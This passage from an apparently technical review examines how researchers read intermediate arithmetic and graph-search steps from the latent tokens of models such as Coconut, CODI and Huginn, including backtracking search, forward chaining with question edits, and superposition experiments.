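| 4 | marker that precedes an answer | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 86 |
| 6 | marker that precedes an answer | 40 |
| 7 | 122 | |

The search begins with 122 and looks for 76 and 46. It finds 46 but no 76 in any of the lists, so the recorded trace fails, and so does every listed alternative. But an unlisted solution, adding all three numbers at once (36 + 46 + 40 = 122), fits the readings well. 4 and 40 appear before 36, 36 and 10 appear before 46, and another 40 appears just before the total.

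The 86 could also come from a valid four-step solution that Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not mention, in which adding Bo's 40 crabs to Rani's 46 gives 86, and adding Monic's 36 gives 122. The search would reject this solution because 86 and its operand 46 first appear in the same reading, and an operand must appear earlier. The rejection is probably right. The 86 is only in seventh place, and the same list contains 56 and 26, so it may be there just because it resembles 46. But a model might add 46 and 40 within a single pass through its layers, in which case 46 and 86 could appear together. The order rule would miss this because it assumes that each step takes at least one latent token.

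### How often the search succeeds

Dilgren and Wiegreffe report full results for the two models built on GPT-2. Each figure is the percentage of problems in which the search found a trace.

| Model and answers | Original trace, strict | Any listed trace, strict | Original trace, lenient | Any listed trace, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, correct | 54 | 65 | 85 | 93 |
| CODI, correct | 5 | 8 | 61 | 71 |
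| Coconut, wrong | 19 | 24 | 29 | 36 |
| CODI, wrong | 2 | 4 | 19 | 24 |

The two models based on Llama-3.2-1B gave results similar to those of CODI on GPT-2. When these three models answered correctly, the search found at least one listed trace in 65 to 71 percent of cases under the lenient rule, but in only 8 to 17 percent under the strict one. Their latent tokens usually show intermediate results without the operands. These models may still calculate the same way as Coconut on GPT-2, because later positions can read the question directly, as the small CODI models of Liang and Pan did with the last input. A model therefore doesn't need to copy the question's numbers into its latent tokens.

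As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five traces from other problems with the same number of steps and searched for those instead. The program found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, even under the lenient rule. This shows that the top-ten lists don't contain so many numbers that any solution would fit.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models probably solve these problems much as a model with a written chain of thought does, by calculating intermediate results and combining them. Their main evidence is that gold traces appear much more often than random ones, and much more often when the models answer correctly than when they answer incorrectly.

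Most of the increase from 54 to 93 percent comes from allowing numbers from the question, and less of it from allowing alternative solutions. With those numbers already allowed, the original trace alone accounts for 85 percent of Coconut's correct answers, and the alternative solutions add 8 points. For CODI, they add 10 points.

Those 8 to 10 percent of cases are the closest the search comes to showing that a model solved a problem in its own way. Even there, the search may have missed the original trace for a trivial reason, such as a decimal that the projection could not show. In the other 85 percent, the model did not necessarily follow the recorded solution, because the search returns the original whenever it finds it. The results don't show how often an alternative was also present. In the ducks problem, readings that contained 9, 13 and 32 would add one to the count for the original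 trace.

### Short solutions leave little to find

The lenient rule makes the search very easy for short problems. In a typical two-step solution, both operands of the first step and one operand of the second are in the question, and the final result is in any correct answer, so only one number is left to find. For the ducks problem, that number is 9 for the original trace and 7, 13 or 32 for the alternatives.

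The order rule doesn't help in these cases either. The question comes before all the latent tokens and the answer comes after them, so the one missing number satisfies the rule wherever it appears. A two-step trace therefore counts as found if that number ranks in the top ten of any latent reading.

Short problems also make up most of the sample. Of the roughly 400 problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, 187 have two steps and 143 have three. The next table gives the success rate under the lenient rule by solution length.

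| Steps | Correct answers, Coconut | Trace found | Correct answers, CODI | Trace found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 13 | 69% |
| 2 | 187 | 99% | 222 | 85% |
| 3 | 143 | 95% | 172 | 73% |
| 4 | 47 | 79% | 88 | 50% |
| 5 | 13 | 38% | 20 | 20% |

One-step problems have no intermediate result, so under the lenient rule the latent tokens needn't contain anything. The few failures presumably involve numbers that the question leaves out or spells differently, such as the 7 days in a week.

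Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline after three steps to the models' limited capacity to maintain longer traces. Some decline would occur anyway, because a longer trace has more numbers that can go missing. If every intermediate result had the same independent chance of appearing, CODI's rate of 85 percent with one such result would fall to 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 52 percent with four. The actual rates are 73, 50 and 20 percent. The rate for three-step problems, which have two intermediate results, is almost exactly as expected, but the rates for longer problems are well below. The gap is even wider for Coconut, where the expected rate at five steps is 96 percent and the actual rate is 38 percent. The five-step figures are rough because they come from only 13 and 20 problems.

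Coconut's decline may have another cause. In the examples that Dilgren and Wiegreffe give, it seems to have room for only three intermediate results before it answers, whereas a five-step solution needs four. In Carmen's problem, the top-ranked results in the second, fifth and seventh readings are 30, 40 and 70. In the crab problem, they are 36, 46 and 122 in the same three readings. In the watermelon problem, which has four steps, the first three results are again in those readings and the last appears only at the answer. Coconut's training fits this explanation, since six latent tokens replace three written steps, with two tokens for each step. If this holds generally, the model has to merge steps on longer problems or do part of the work elsewhere, as it seems to have done in the crab problem. These few examples can't establish the pattern, but it would be easy to check on the full test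 set.

The strict rule is a much better test for Coconut. In Carmen's problem, it requires six numbers to appear in the latent readings, with the operands before their results. Coconut on GPT-2 passes in 68 percent of two-step problems and 70 percent of three-step problems. The operands also help identify the step that produced a result. For example, a 9 that follows 16, 3 and 4 fits the original ducks solution better than a 9 on its own.

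### What the random traces rule out

The comparison with random traces shows that the matches are not mere chance, but random traces are a weak baseline under the lenient rule. That rule accepts numbers from the question, which is where a gold trace gets its operands, so few of its numbers have to appear in the latent readings. The rule hardly helps a random trace, which comes from another problem and usually has different operands. A random two-step trace may therefore require four numbers in the latent readings where the gold trace requires one.

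Random traces may also fail before the search reaches the latent tokens. The published procedure first checks for the final answer at the answer position. A trace from another problem usually ends in a different number, so most random traces would fail this check if the program applied it to them. The baseline would then be a poor measure of how easily a wrong trace can fit the latent readings.

A harder baseline would use wrong steps built from the numbers in the same question. For the ducks problem, these could include 16 + 3 = 19 or 16 × 4 = 64, which a confused solver might compute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's baseline contains no such traces. It also doesn't compare valid solutions to the same problem with each other, which would be necessary to decide between the 7 and the 13. Comparison with random traces can show that the readings are about the right problem, but not which solution the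 model used.

Readable results may have nothing to do with latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found more readable intermediate results overall in a comparison model that never feeds its hidden states back than in CODI.

### Correct solutions behind wrong answers

The four models contain a complete gold trace for 24 to 36 percent of the problems they get wrong. In one of these problems, Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and then has $100, and the model must find how much she had at the start. The recorded solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the model treated the allowance as a loss and added the 40 to the 100.

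The search still found the gold trace. The 5 and 8 are in the first reading, the 40 is in the second and the 100 is in the fourth. The 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, which is high enough for the search to count it. The model's wrong solution uses the same 5, 8, 40 and 100 and differs from the gold trace only in the last operation. The search ignores operations, so its match depends on the 60, which the model did not give as its answer.

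This case shows that a model can have a complete valid trace in its readings and still follow something else. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that in such cases an incorrect trace is encoded more strongly than the gold one. A model could also follow one valid trace while its readings contain another, but nobody would notice because the answer would still be right.

The difference between right and wrong answers is also smaller than it looks, because the search can always begin for a correct answer, but for a wrong answer it can begin only if the correct number is among the top ten at the answer position. This was true for 369 of 793 wrong answers (46.5 percent) with Coconut on GPT-2 and 337 of 675 (49.9 percent) with CODI on GPT-2.

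The reported 36 and 24 percent appear to be shares of all wrong answers. If so, the search succeeded for about 77 percent of the wrong answers where it began in Coconut and 48 percent in CODI, compared with 93 and 71 percent for correct answers. The gap between right and wrong answers narrows from 57 points to 16 for Coconut and from 47 to 23 for CODI. The wrong answers where the search began are mostly near misses, in which the model ranked the right answer fairly high, so it isn't surprising that they contain much of the right calculation. But the narrower gap means that a good part of the contrast between right and wrong answers comes from the answer position and not from the latent tokens.

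### Traces that the search misses

Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that their figures are a lower bound, because the search can fail even when the readings make sense. They examined problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly but for which the search found no match, and identified three causes: the list of solutions did not include the model's, the projection could not show a number properly, or the readings contained most of the trace but lacked one part.

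The crab problem is an example of an incomplete list. In the watermelon problem, the search failed because of notation. A farm has 120 watermelons, of which Ashlyn harvests 30 percent and later three quarters of the rest. The results in the recorded solution are 36, 84, 63 and 21, and all four rank first in the readings, in the right order. But the recorded solution writes 30 percent as 30/100, and the 100 appears neither in the question nor in the vectors. A person looking at these readings would conclude that the model had probably followed the recorded solution.

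The failure is harder to interpret in the recycling problem, where only the 21 is missing. The model may have combined the last two steps and so followed another unlisted solution, or the projection may have garbled the 21, in which case the model may have followed the recorded solution.

The argument for a lower bound is sound if the aim is to count how often the readings contain some valid solution, because the search certainly misses some. But the search can also count too many, because a "1" is enough to match 1.25, and under the lenient rule a single number can complete a trace. False matches are probably less common than misses, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not examine the successful matches in the same way.

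A model could follow a listed solution less often than these figures indicate. Bailey's problem counts as a match even though the model followed another calculation, and in the yogurt problem the same readings satisfy the rules for two different solutions. A search with better lists and projections would find more traces, and for many problems it would find traces of more than one solution.

The error analysis also covers only Coconut on GPT-2, the model with the fewest failures. Coconut left about 7 percent of its correct answers without a match, or fewer than 30 problems. CODI on GPT-2 left 29 percent, or about 150. Some of these surely have the same harmless causes, but CODI's readings contain fewer numbers than Coconut's, so when a trace is missing there is less evidence of what the model did instead.

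## Telling candidate solutions apart by changing the question

The backtracking search can find only solutions that someone has listed in advance, and it ignores the operations that connect the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised a second method, forward chaining, which needs no known solution. They guess which calculation produced a number in the readings, change a number in the question, and check whether the reading changes as it should if the guess is right.

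For example, a 9 in the readings for the ducks problem could be the number of eggs left to sell, 16 − 3 − 4. It could also be 3 + 4 + 2, a meaningless sum of the eggs Janet uses and the price of an egg. If the ducks laid 17 eggs, the subtraction would give 10 and the sum would still give 9. Changing the price can also distinguish 9 × 2 from 9 + 9. If eggs cost $3 each, the multiplication would give 27 and the addition would still give 18.

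### How forward chaining works

The method goes through the readings in order and then assembles a solution:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a reading as the result of a step. If the top ten tokens include no whole number, skip the reading.
2. Collect the numbers the model could have used. These are the numbers in the question, the top whole number in each earlier reading, and all the whole numbers in the top ten of one particular earlier reading (one position back for Coconut, two for CODI).
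3. List every way to get the result from two or three of these numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.
4. Test these candidates one at a time. Change a number in the question that the candidate depends on, run the model again, and see whether the top whole number at the same position matches the candidate's new result. Do this three times, and accept the first candidate that passes enough checks.
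5. Find the earliest step that produces the model's answer and work backwards, adding the steps that produced its operands. The trace counts as verified if every step in it does.

The checks are necessary because many calculations give the right number by coincidence. Three numbers, each used at most once, can form 120 expressions with two or three operands, and ten numbers can form nearly 12,000. Many of these are rearrangements of each other, but plenty of different calculations remain.

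Because the last stage starts from the model's own answer, forward chaining can also look for the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In Bailey's allowance problem, where Coconut answered 140 instead of 60, forward chaining could test whether the model calculated 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 + 40 = 140. If the allowance were changed to $6, these steps would give 48 and 148.

The method assumes that the model carries out the same step at the same position when only the numbers change. Dilgren and Wiegreffe base this assumption on earlier evidence that CODI stores the first two results of three-step problems in its third and fifth latent tokens.

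### The medals problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate the method with the Llama version of CODI. In their example, Ali has won 22 medals for counting and Izzy has won 5 fewer. The model must find how many medals people have received for counting, which is ten times Ali and Izzy's combined total. The correct answer is 390.

The first reading contains no whole number. The second has 39, but the program finds no way to make 39 from 22, 5 and 10, so it moves on. The top whole number in the third reading is 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The table gives each candidate's prediction for four changes to the question and the model's third reading after each change.

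| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The solution 5 + 22 − 10 passed one of its three checks, which used the first, second and third changes. The solution 22 − 5 passed all three of its checks, which used the first, second and fourth changes.

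Some of these checks were more informative than others. The difference between the candidates is (22 − 5) − (5 + 22 − 10) = 10 − 2 × 5, which is zero only because 10 happens to be twice 5. The 22 cancels out, so changing it cannot distinguish the candidates. Two of the three checks that 22 − 5 passed changed the 22, so only the change from 5 to 6 was evidence for it over the alternative. The program also changes only numbers that the candidate contains. It changed the 10 because 5 + 22 − 10 contains it, and would not otherwise have checked that the 17 stays the same when the 10 changes.

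If one successful check is enough, 5 + 22 − 10 also qualifies, and the outcome depends on which candidate the program tries first. When operands come from equally trusted sources, the published procedure tries candidates with fewer operands first, which favours 22 − 5. But the worked example tests 5 + 22 − 10 first, so the one-check rule would have accepted the wrong step.

The program then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth reading, with three successful checks, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer position, with two. The full trace of 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 matches the recorded solution. The trace counts as verified if each step must pass at least one or two checks, but not if each must pass all three.

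### Calculations that no edit can separate

Suppose two candidate solutions compute f(x) and g(x) from the question's original numbers, x, and both give the observed reading. Changing the numbers to x′ separates the candidates only if f(x′) ≠ g(x′). If f and g are algebraically identical, as with 16 − 3 − 4 and 16 − (3 + 4) in the ducks problem, no change to the numbers can separate them.

A less obvious case is in the medals problem, where you can find the combined total by doubling Ali's 22 medals and subtracting 5 (2 × 22 − 5 = 39). This gives the same total as 22 + (22 − 5) whatever the numbers are, but without computing the intermediate 17. Forward chaining did not produce this solution because the question contains no 2 and the program evidently doesn't use the 22 twice in one step.

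The model may have found the total in a way like this. The 39 appears in the second reading, before the 17, and the total also came first when the 5 was changed to a 6. Izzy then had 16 medals, and the total should have been 38. The third reading correctly showed 16, but the second and fifth readings had 40 in first place and 38 in second. The model answered 400 instead of 380.

If the model had added 22 and 16 to get the total in the fifth reading, repeating an error from the second reading would be a strange coincidence. More likely, it estimated the total early and carried it forward. The 16 might then not have affected the answer, although the model could also have worked out Izzy's medals while processing the question and added them wrongly before the second reading. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't discuss this, and one run can't settle it. But it suggests that errors could help distinguish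 solutions that give the same correct answer, since equivalent calculations must agree only when the model does them correctly.

### Results on 460 problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied forward chaining to 460 test problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a verified trace for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of its three checks, 84 percent when it had to pass at least two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The best result of the backtracking search was also 93 percent, but that figure measures something different on a different set of problems.

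The strictest rule probably rejects many correct traces. A three-step trace has to pass nine checks, and even if the model followed that trace and had a 95 percent chance of passing each check, it would pass all nine only 63 percent of the time. Occasional slips on edited questions, like the 40 in the medals problem, could therefore explain most of the fall from 93 to 67 percent. The one-check rule can accept a wrong candidate that shares a number with the right one. Requiring two checks reduces this risk, but 5 + 22 − 10 would still have passed if two of its three checks had changed the 22.

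For wrong answers, the share of verified traces was up to 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which may make it more likely to miscalculate. Some of the gap could also come from the method, because it accepts only exact arithmetic. If a model tries to add 22 and 16 and gets 40, the program cannot list 22 + 16 as a candidate for the 40. A model is also likely to be less reliable on edited versions of a problem it got wrong. Whatever the cause, a missing trace could serve as a warning that an answer is wrong, and unlike the backtracking search, this test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

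Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama-3.2-1B changed CODI's share of verified traces by at most 8 points, and CODI's intermediate results still tended to be the top whole numbers in their readings. The same replacement lowered Coconut's share by up to 49 points. Coconut on GPT-2 had between 67 and 93 percent of its correct answers verified, so a 49-point loss would leave at most 44 percent.

Model size may not explain the difference between the GPT-2 and Llama results. Coconut on GPT-2 trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and used two latent tokens for each written step they replaced. The Llama version trained for 10 epochs and used one token per step, which left less room for operands to appear in one reading and a result in the next. It also solved only 35.7 percent of the arithmetic problems, 9.6 points below the published figure for that combination. When Dilgren and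 Wiegreffe replaced its latent tokens with averages, it lost much less accuracy than the GPT-2 version did, which suggests that it did less of its computation in those tokens and that there was less there to detect.

### Where the checks fail

The 460 problems are fewer than half of the 1,194 in the backtracking search, because forward chaining works only on questions that meet strict conditions. Every number in the question and the recorded solution has to be different, so that the program changes the right one, and each has to be a single token. Each step must also depend on at least one number in the question, so the method can't test a step such as 24 × 7 = 168 (the hours in a week) if neither 24 nor 7 is in the question. The method is also poorly suited to logic problems, where several steps may have the same result, such as "true".

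A model may also change its method when the numbers change. In the yogurt problem, four yogurts cost $5, and CODI's readings suggest that it counts 15 groups of four. If the offer became five yogurts for $5, each would cost $1, and the model could go straight from 60 yogurts to $60. The check would then fail even if the candidate was right for the original problem. A failed check can mean that the candidate was wrong, the model switched solutions, or it made an arithmetic error. These cases can't be told apart from the pass count alone.

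Short problems cause the opposite trouble, as they did in the backtracking search. If someone has 30 apples, gives away 4 and eats 6, the usual solution is 30 − 4 = 26 and then 26 − 6 = 20. The published rules seem to also allow the single step 30 − 4 − 6 = 20 at the answer position, with no 26 in the latent readings. The three checks would then test only whether the model answers similar questions correctly, which a model could do without using its latent tokens. This matters only when the readings lack a usable intermediate result, because the program prefers verified ones when it finds them.

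Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the trace. Changing the question affects both the latent tokens and the answer, so both can change as expected even if the number read from the tokens doesn't contribute to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat verified traces as evidence of the solution the model implements, but their checks don't intervene on the latent tokens themselves.

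### Later work

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes the Dilgren and Wiegreffe approach as a heuristic for mathematical reasoning that partly recovers intermediate computations. It also points to an alternative from Wei and colleagues, who train a decoder together with the model, using a written reasoning step as the target for each latent state. Such a decoder can produce the operation as well as the numbers, so a researcher doesn't have to guess the operation.

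*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a different kind of latent reasoning. Its model starts with random noise, turns it into a latent "thought" in small steps, and generates the answer from the thought and the question. A decoder can turn the thought into written steps, with or without seeing the question. A decoder that sees the question might reconstruct a plausible solution from it, so the version without the question is a cleaner test of what the thought contains. The model doesn't need the decoded text to answer, and the text could describe a different valid solution from the one the model used.

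Edits can also test a model without any readings. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, changed ProsQA problems so that the correct category became the wrong one and vice versa. They altered a link on the path to the original answer, then used an exhaustive graph search to confirm that the path no longer existed and that a path now led to the other category. This gave them 405 pairs of original and edited problems. Their main measure is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer:

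CFR = P(correct on the edited problem | correct on the original)

Counterfactual responsiveness (CFR) was 72.5 percent for a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, 16.6 percent for Coconut, 3.8 percent for CODI and 0.3 percent for a model that answered immediately. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original problems, but it usually kept its old answer after the edit. A control on 345 problems late in training showed that the edits did not simply confuse the models. Accuracy was 96.8 percent after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9 percent after edits that changed it.

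Jin and colleagues also measured Coconut during training. As it moved from two latent tokens to three, its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, while its CFR fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. CFR fell most on three-step problems, which had just lost their last written step. Postponing the transition by six epochs delayed the fall by six epochs. In a shorter version of the training, the final CFR rose from 10 to 30 percent when the researchers trained each latent token to predict the category that its deleted step had reached.

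These results make it unlikely that Coconut usually solves ProsQA by following the links, even when it answers correctly. They don't carry over directly to arithmetic, where changing a number often did change the readings as predicted. A high CFR would not identify the model's solution, because a model using a shortcut could also respond correctly to the edits, as Jin and colleagues note.

The experiment leaves out the problems that would best show which of several valid solutions the model follows. In 95 of the 500 test problems, no single change could reverse the answer because there were extra paths to the correct category. In such a problem, one could cut one valid path, leave another intact, and see whether the model becomes less certain of its answer. If cutting one path reduced its certainty much more than cutting the other, the model would probably depend more on that path.

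## Whether the hidden states hold one solution or several

Researchers use "superposition" for two claims. One is that a latent token holds several candidate next steps, most of them wrong. The other is that the latent tokens hold several complete solutions, all of them valid. In the ducks problem, a vector that pointed to 9, 19 and 64 would hold three candidates for the first result, but only 9 belongs to a valid solution. Vectors that pointed to 9 and 32 would instead hold parts of two valid solutions.

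Most experiments test the first claim. Evidence for that claim doesn't show which valid solution a model follows, or whether it holds more than one, because a model could weigh many wrong steps before reaching a single solution.

### Coconut as a breadth-first search

Breadth-first search explores every node one link from the start, then every node two links away, and so on. Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut searches ProsQA graphs in this way. To test this, they cut the latent reasoning short, made the model write the remaining steps as text, and recorded how likely it was to begin with each category.

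In one problem, a character called Alex is linked to four categories. After one latent token, the model's first choice was lempus, with a probability of 0.33. After two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through grimpus, another of the four. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept several branches open instead of committing to lempus. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several categories after the first latent token and more concentrated after the second.

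These probabilities come from the text after the latent tokens, where the model still has access to the question, so the alternatives need not have been in the latent tokens. Any language model also spreads its probabilities when the next word is uncertain, whether or not it is searching. Hao and colleagues' results add to the doubt. When they replaced the latent tokens with a special pause token and kept the staged training, the model scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA, compared with 97.0 percent for Coconut. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* examines search-like patterns in control models of this kind.

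### A network built to search in parallel

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that latent tokens can carry out a breadth-first search. Their task has the same form as ProsQA. Let V(c) be the set of nodes within c links of the start, and u(v) the embedding of node v. Zhu and colleagues designed a two-layer network whose latent token after c steps is:

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v), summed over all v in V(c)

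The latent token is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes reached so far, scaled to length 1. The embeddings are perpendicular to one another, so the network can detect which nodes the sum contains.

The first layer copies the two ends of each link onto the marker that closes the link in the prompt. The second layer compares the current latent token, which is a sum of nodes, with the start of every link. If the sum already contains a link's start, the layer adds the node at the other end. A filter then removes weak signals and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. The network answers by checking which of the two destinations is in the sum.

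The ProsQA problem about Tom, with its shorter path to lempus and its detour through gerpus, shows what this means for valid solutions. Using only the links on these two paths, the latent tokens would contain:

| Links followed | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1.00 |
| 1 | Tom, terpus | 0.71 |
| 2 | Tom, terpus, brimpus, gerpus | 0.50 |
| 3 | Tom, terpus, brimpus, gerpus, lempus | 0.45 |

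After three links the sum contains lempus and not scrompus, so the network answers correctly. The shorter path adds lempus to the sum. The longer path reaches lempus one step later, but the sum doesn't change because it records only which nodes the network has reached, not how it reached them. Such a network holds many next steps at once, but its last vector can't show which valid path led to the answer.

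The search needs no more latent tokens than the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth network that writes out its steps needs on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning could use fewer steps.

They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, while a two-layer network that wrote out its steps solved about 75 percent and a 12-layer network that did the same solved 83 percent. At the first latent token, links from nodes within reach received an average attention score of 2.12, and other links received 0.04. By the fourth token, the links on the recorded path received 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all links within reach. The trained network therefore increasingly favoured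 one path, whereas the designed one weights all nodes equally.

Training may encourage some of the spread. The network was trained to predict the i-th node on the recorded path after i latent tokens. A network that can't yet identify that node does best by dividing its probability among the plausible ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a related explanation for a simplified two-layer model. The strength with which that model follows local links stays bounded during training, so it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

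### Candidates that collapse and candidates that survive

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in three kinds of model. They define a hidden state as being in superposition if it encodes a distribution over several possible continuations, which is the first of the two claims.

They began with models that had no training in latent reasoning. A method called Soft Thinking gives such a model a weighted mixture of word embeddings as its next input, with the model's own next-word probabilities as the weights. If the model used the alternatives in the mixture, vocabulary projections from its layers should have a higher entropy than with ordinary tokens. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread:

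H = −Σ p log p

In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the entropy was nearly identical for mixed and ordinary tokens at all five layers tested. The mixed-token and ordinary-token runs could have produced different reasoning, so the researchers also replaced single mixed tokens with the most likely word in the mixture. The hidden states hardly changed. The average cosine similarity between the states before and after the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

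The mixtures contained few alternatives, with an average entropy of 0.18 in their weights, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely words. Even when the researchers gave equal weight to the top 3, 10 or 15 words, the middle layers still processed the mixture much like its top word. They attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting one particular next word. In Pythia-1B, the final-layer entropy for mixtures of random words began near its maximum and fell gradually during pretraining.

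The second kind of model was Coconut, made by fine-tuning GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues sorted the categories in each reading into the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, the correct next step ranked highest until the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer dominated from the first reading. Removing the latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in each of the four models. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it through the latent tokens.

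However, on 17 of 500 test problems, Coconut on GPT-2 was right only with its latent tokens. In these cases the final answer received just 25 to 35 percent of the probability among the categories, so the latent tokens may help produce the answer on a small share of problems.

These results are hard to reconcile with the search that Hao and colleagues described in the same kind of model. The difference may come from their method, which made the model write a next step. The model may write a plausible step even if the latent tokens already hold the answer.

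The third kind of model consisted of small networks trained from scratch on a version of ProsQA with only 40 symbols. Here the two-layer network's latent tokens did hold several candidates. The correct next step usually had the largest share, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial one. Removing the latent tokens lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. That figure comes from a single run, and the averages over three runs are less extreme:

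| Layers | With latent tokens, single run | Without, single run | With, mean of three | Without, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent accuracy. The network scored 13.8 percent, so it was probably naming neither option most of the time. This suggests that removing the latent tokens disrupted its ability to answer, as well as depriving it of information. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two options, so answers outside those options could not lower the score. The drops of 1 and 81 points may therefore not be fully comparable, although the difference between them is probably too large to come from the scoring alone.

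Training from scratch was not enough to preserve the candidates. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, the final answer appeared early on three-step problems, and accuracy fell much less on average. A deeper network can follow more links in a single pass, so it may depend less on latent tokens.

Width also affected accuracy. A two-layer network with 768 entries per vector scored 96.0 percent, while a 12-layer network with 320 entries per vector scored 72.4 percent, though both had about 15 million parameters. This fits the design by Zhu and colleagues, which needs enough dimensions to keep the nodes apart.

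Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also question whether mixing single tokens is useful. Many of the Soft Thinking mixtures combined punctuation marks, such as two kinds of opening bracket. The researchers suggest that useful parallel exploration would require superposing entire reasoning strategies. Their experiments don't test this idea, which is close to the second claim.

### Fewer candidates after each latent token

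School arithmetic is better for looking for alternative solutions, because Coconut relies more on its latent tokens there. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) first mixed examples from earlier training stages into later ones so that Coconut could continue in text after any number of latent tokens. This also raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 34.1 to 41.1 percent.

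The model then produced one to five latent tokens and sampled 100 written continuations from that point. For comparison, a model that wrote out every step produced its first steps without randomness and sampled the rest. The table gives the average number of different next steps and final answers per problem.

| Steps before sampling | Next steps, latent | Next steps, written | Final answers, latent | Final answers, written |
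|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Latent tokens left far more possibilities open than written steps did, but the number fell in both as the solution progressed. Cui and colleagues argue that the number would keep growing in a true breadth-first search, and they interpret the decline in latent tokens as pruning, in which the model drops some candidates as it goes. The decline alone is weak evidence about the type of search, because any calculation leaves fewer possibilities as it approaches its answer.

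The number of different final answers also can't show that the model holds several valid solutions, because all valid solutions to a problem give the same answer. If 100 continuations end in 28 different answers, at least 27 of those answers are wrong. Some of the variety may be imprecision, like the 14 and 16 that appeared alongside the 15 in CODI's readings for the yogurt problem.

Having more candidates didn't make the model's most common answer more accurate. After one latent token, at least one of the 100 continuations was correct for 82.3 percent of problems, compared with 62.2 percent after one written step. But the most common answer was correct about equally often, for 44.2 percent of problems with the latent token and 44.1 percent with the written step. After five steps, it was correct less often with latent tokens (39.4 percent) than with written steps (43.6 percent).

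The different next steps are more relevant to the second claim, since they could include both 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 3 = 13 for the ducks problem. Cui and colleagues count the steps but don't check which are valid. Comparing the steps with a list of known solutions would show whether one latent token can lead to several valid continuations.

Cui and colleagues also propose that closer supervision of the latent tokens discourages shortcuts but leaves fewer candidates. With GPT-2, the modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers per problem, while CoLaR, which trains each latent token to match an average over several written tokens, gave 3.2. But with Llama-3.2-1B, CoLaR gave 7.6 and the less closely supervised CODI gave 6.4, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

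### Switching between answers in a looped model

A model can also consider alternatives one after another. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, ran the looped model Huginn for 30 repetitions on 260 four-option questions and used the coda lens to read the probability of each option after every repetition. Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, so each reading also gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped there.

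In one example, Huginn was asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. It first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a switch when one option leads for at least three repetitions in a row, and a different option later does the same and becomes the final answer. Switches occurred in 32 percent of cases, and accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases than in the rest.

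In 72 percent of switches, Huginn abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent for four options, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, so the chance rate should be 33 percent, which is still far below 72. The new choice was correct in 52 percent of switches.

Huginn explored for 54 percent more steps on the original questions than on easier versions with implausible wrong options. This supports the idea that the model was comparing the options. But the readings track the probability of each answer, and only one answer is right. If Huginn reached "echinoderm" by two different lines of reasoning, both would add to the same probability.

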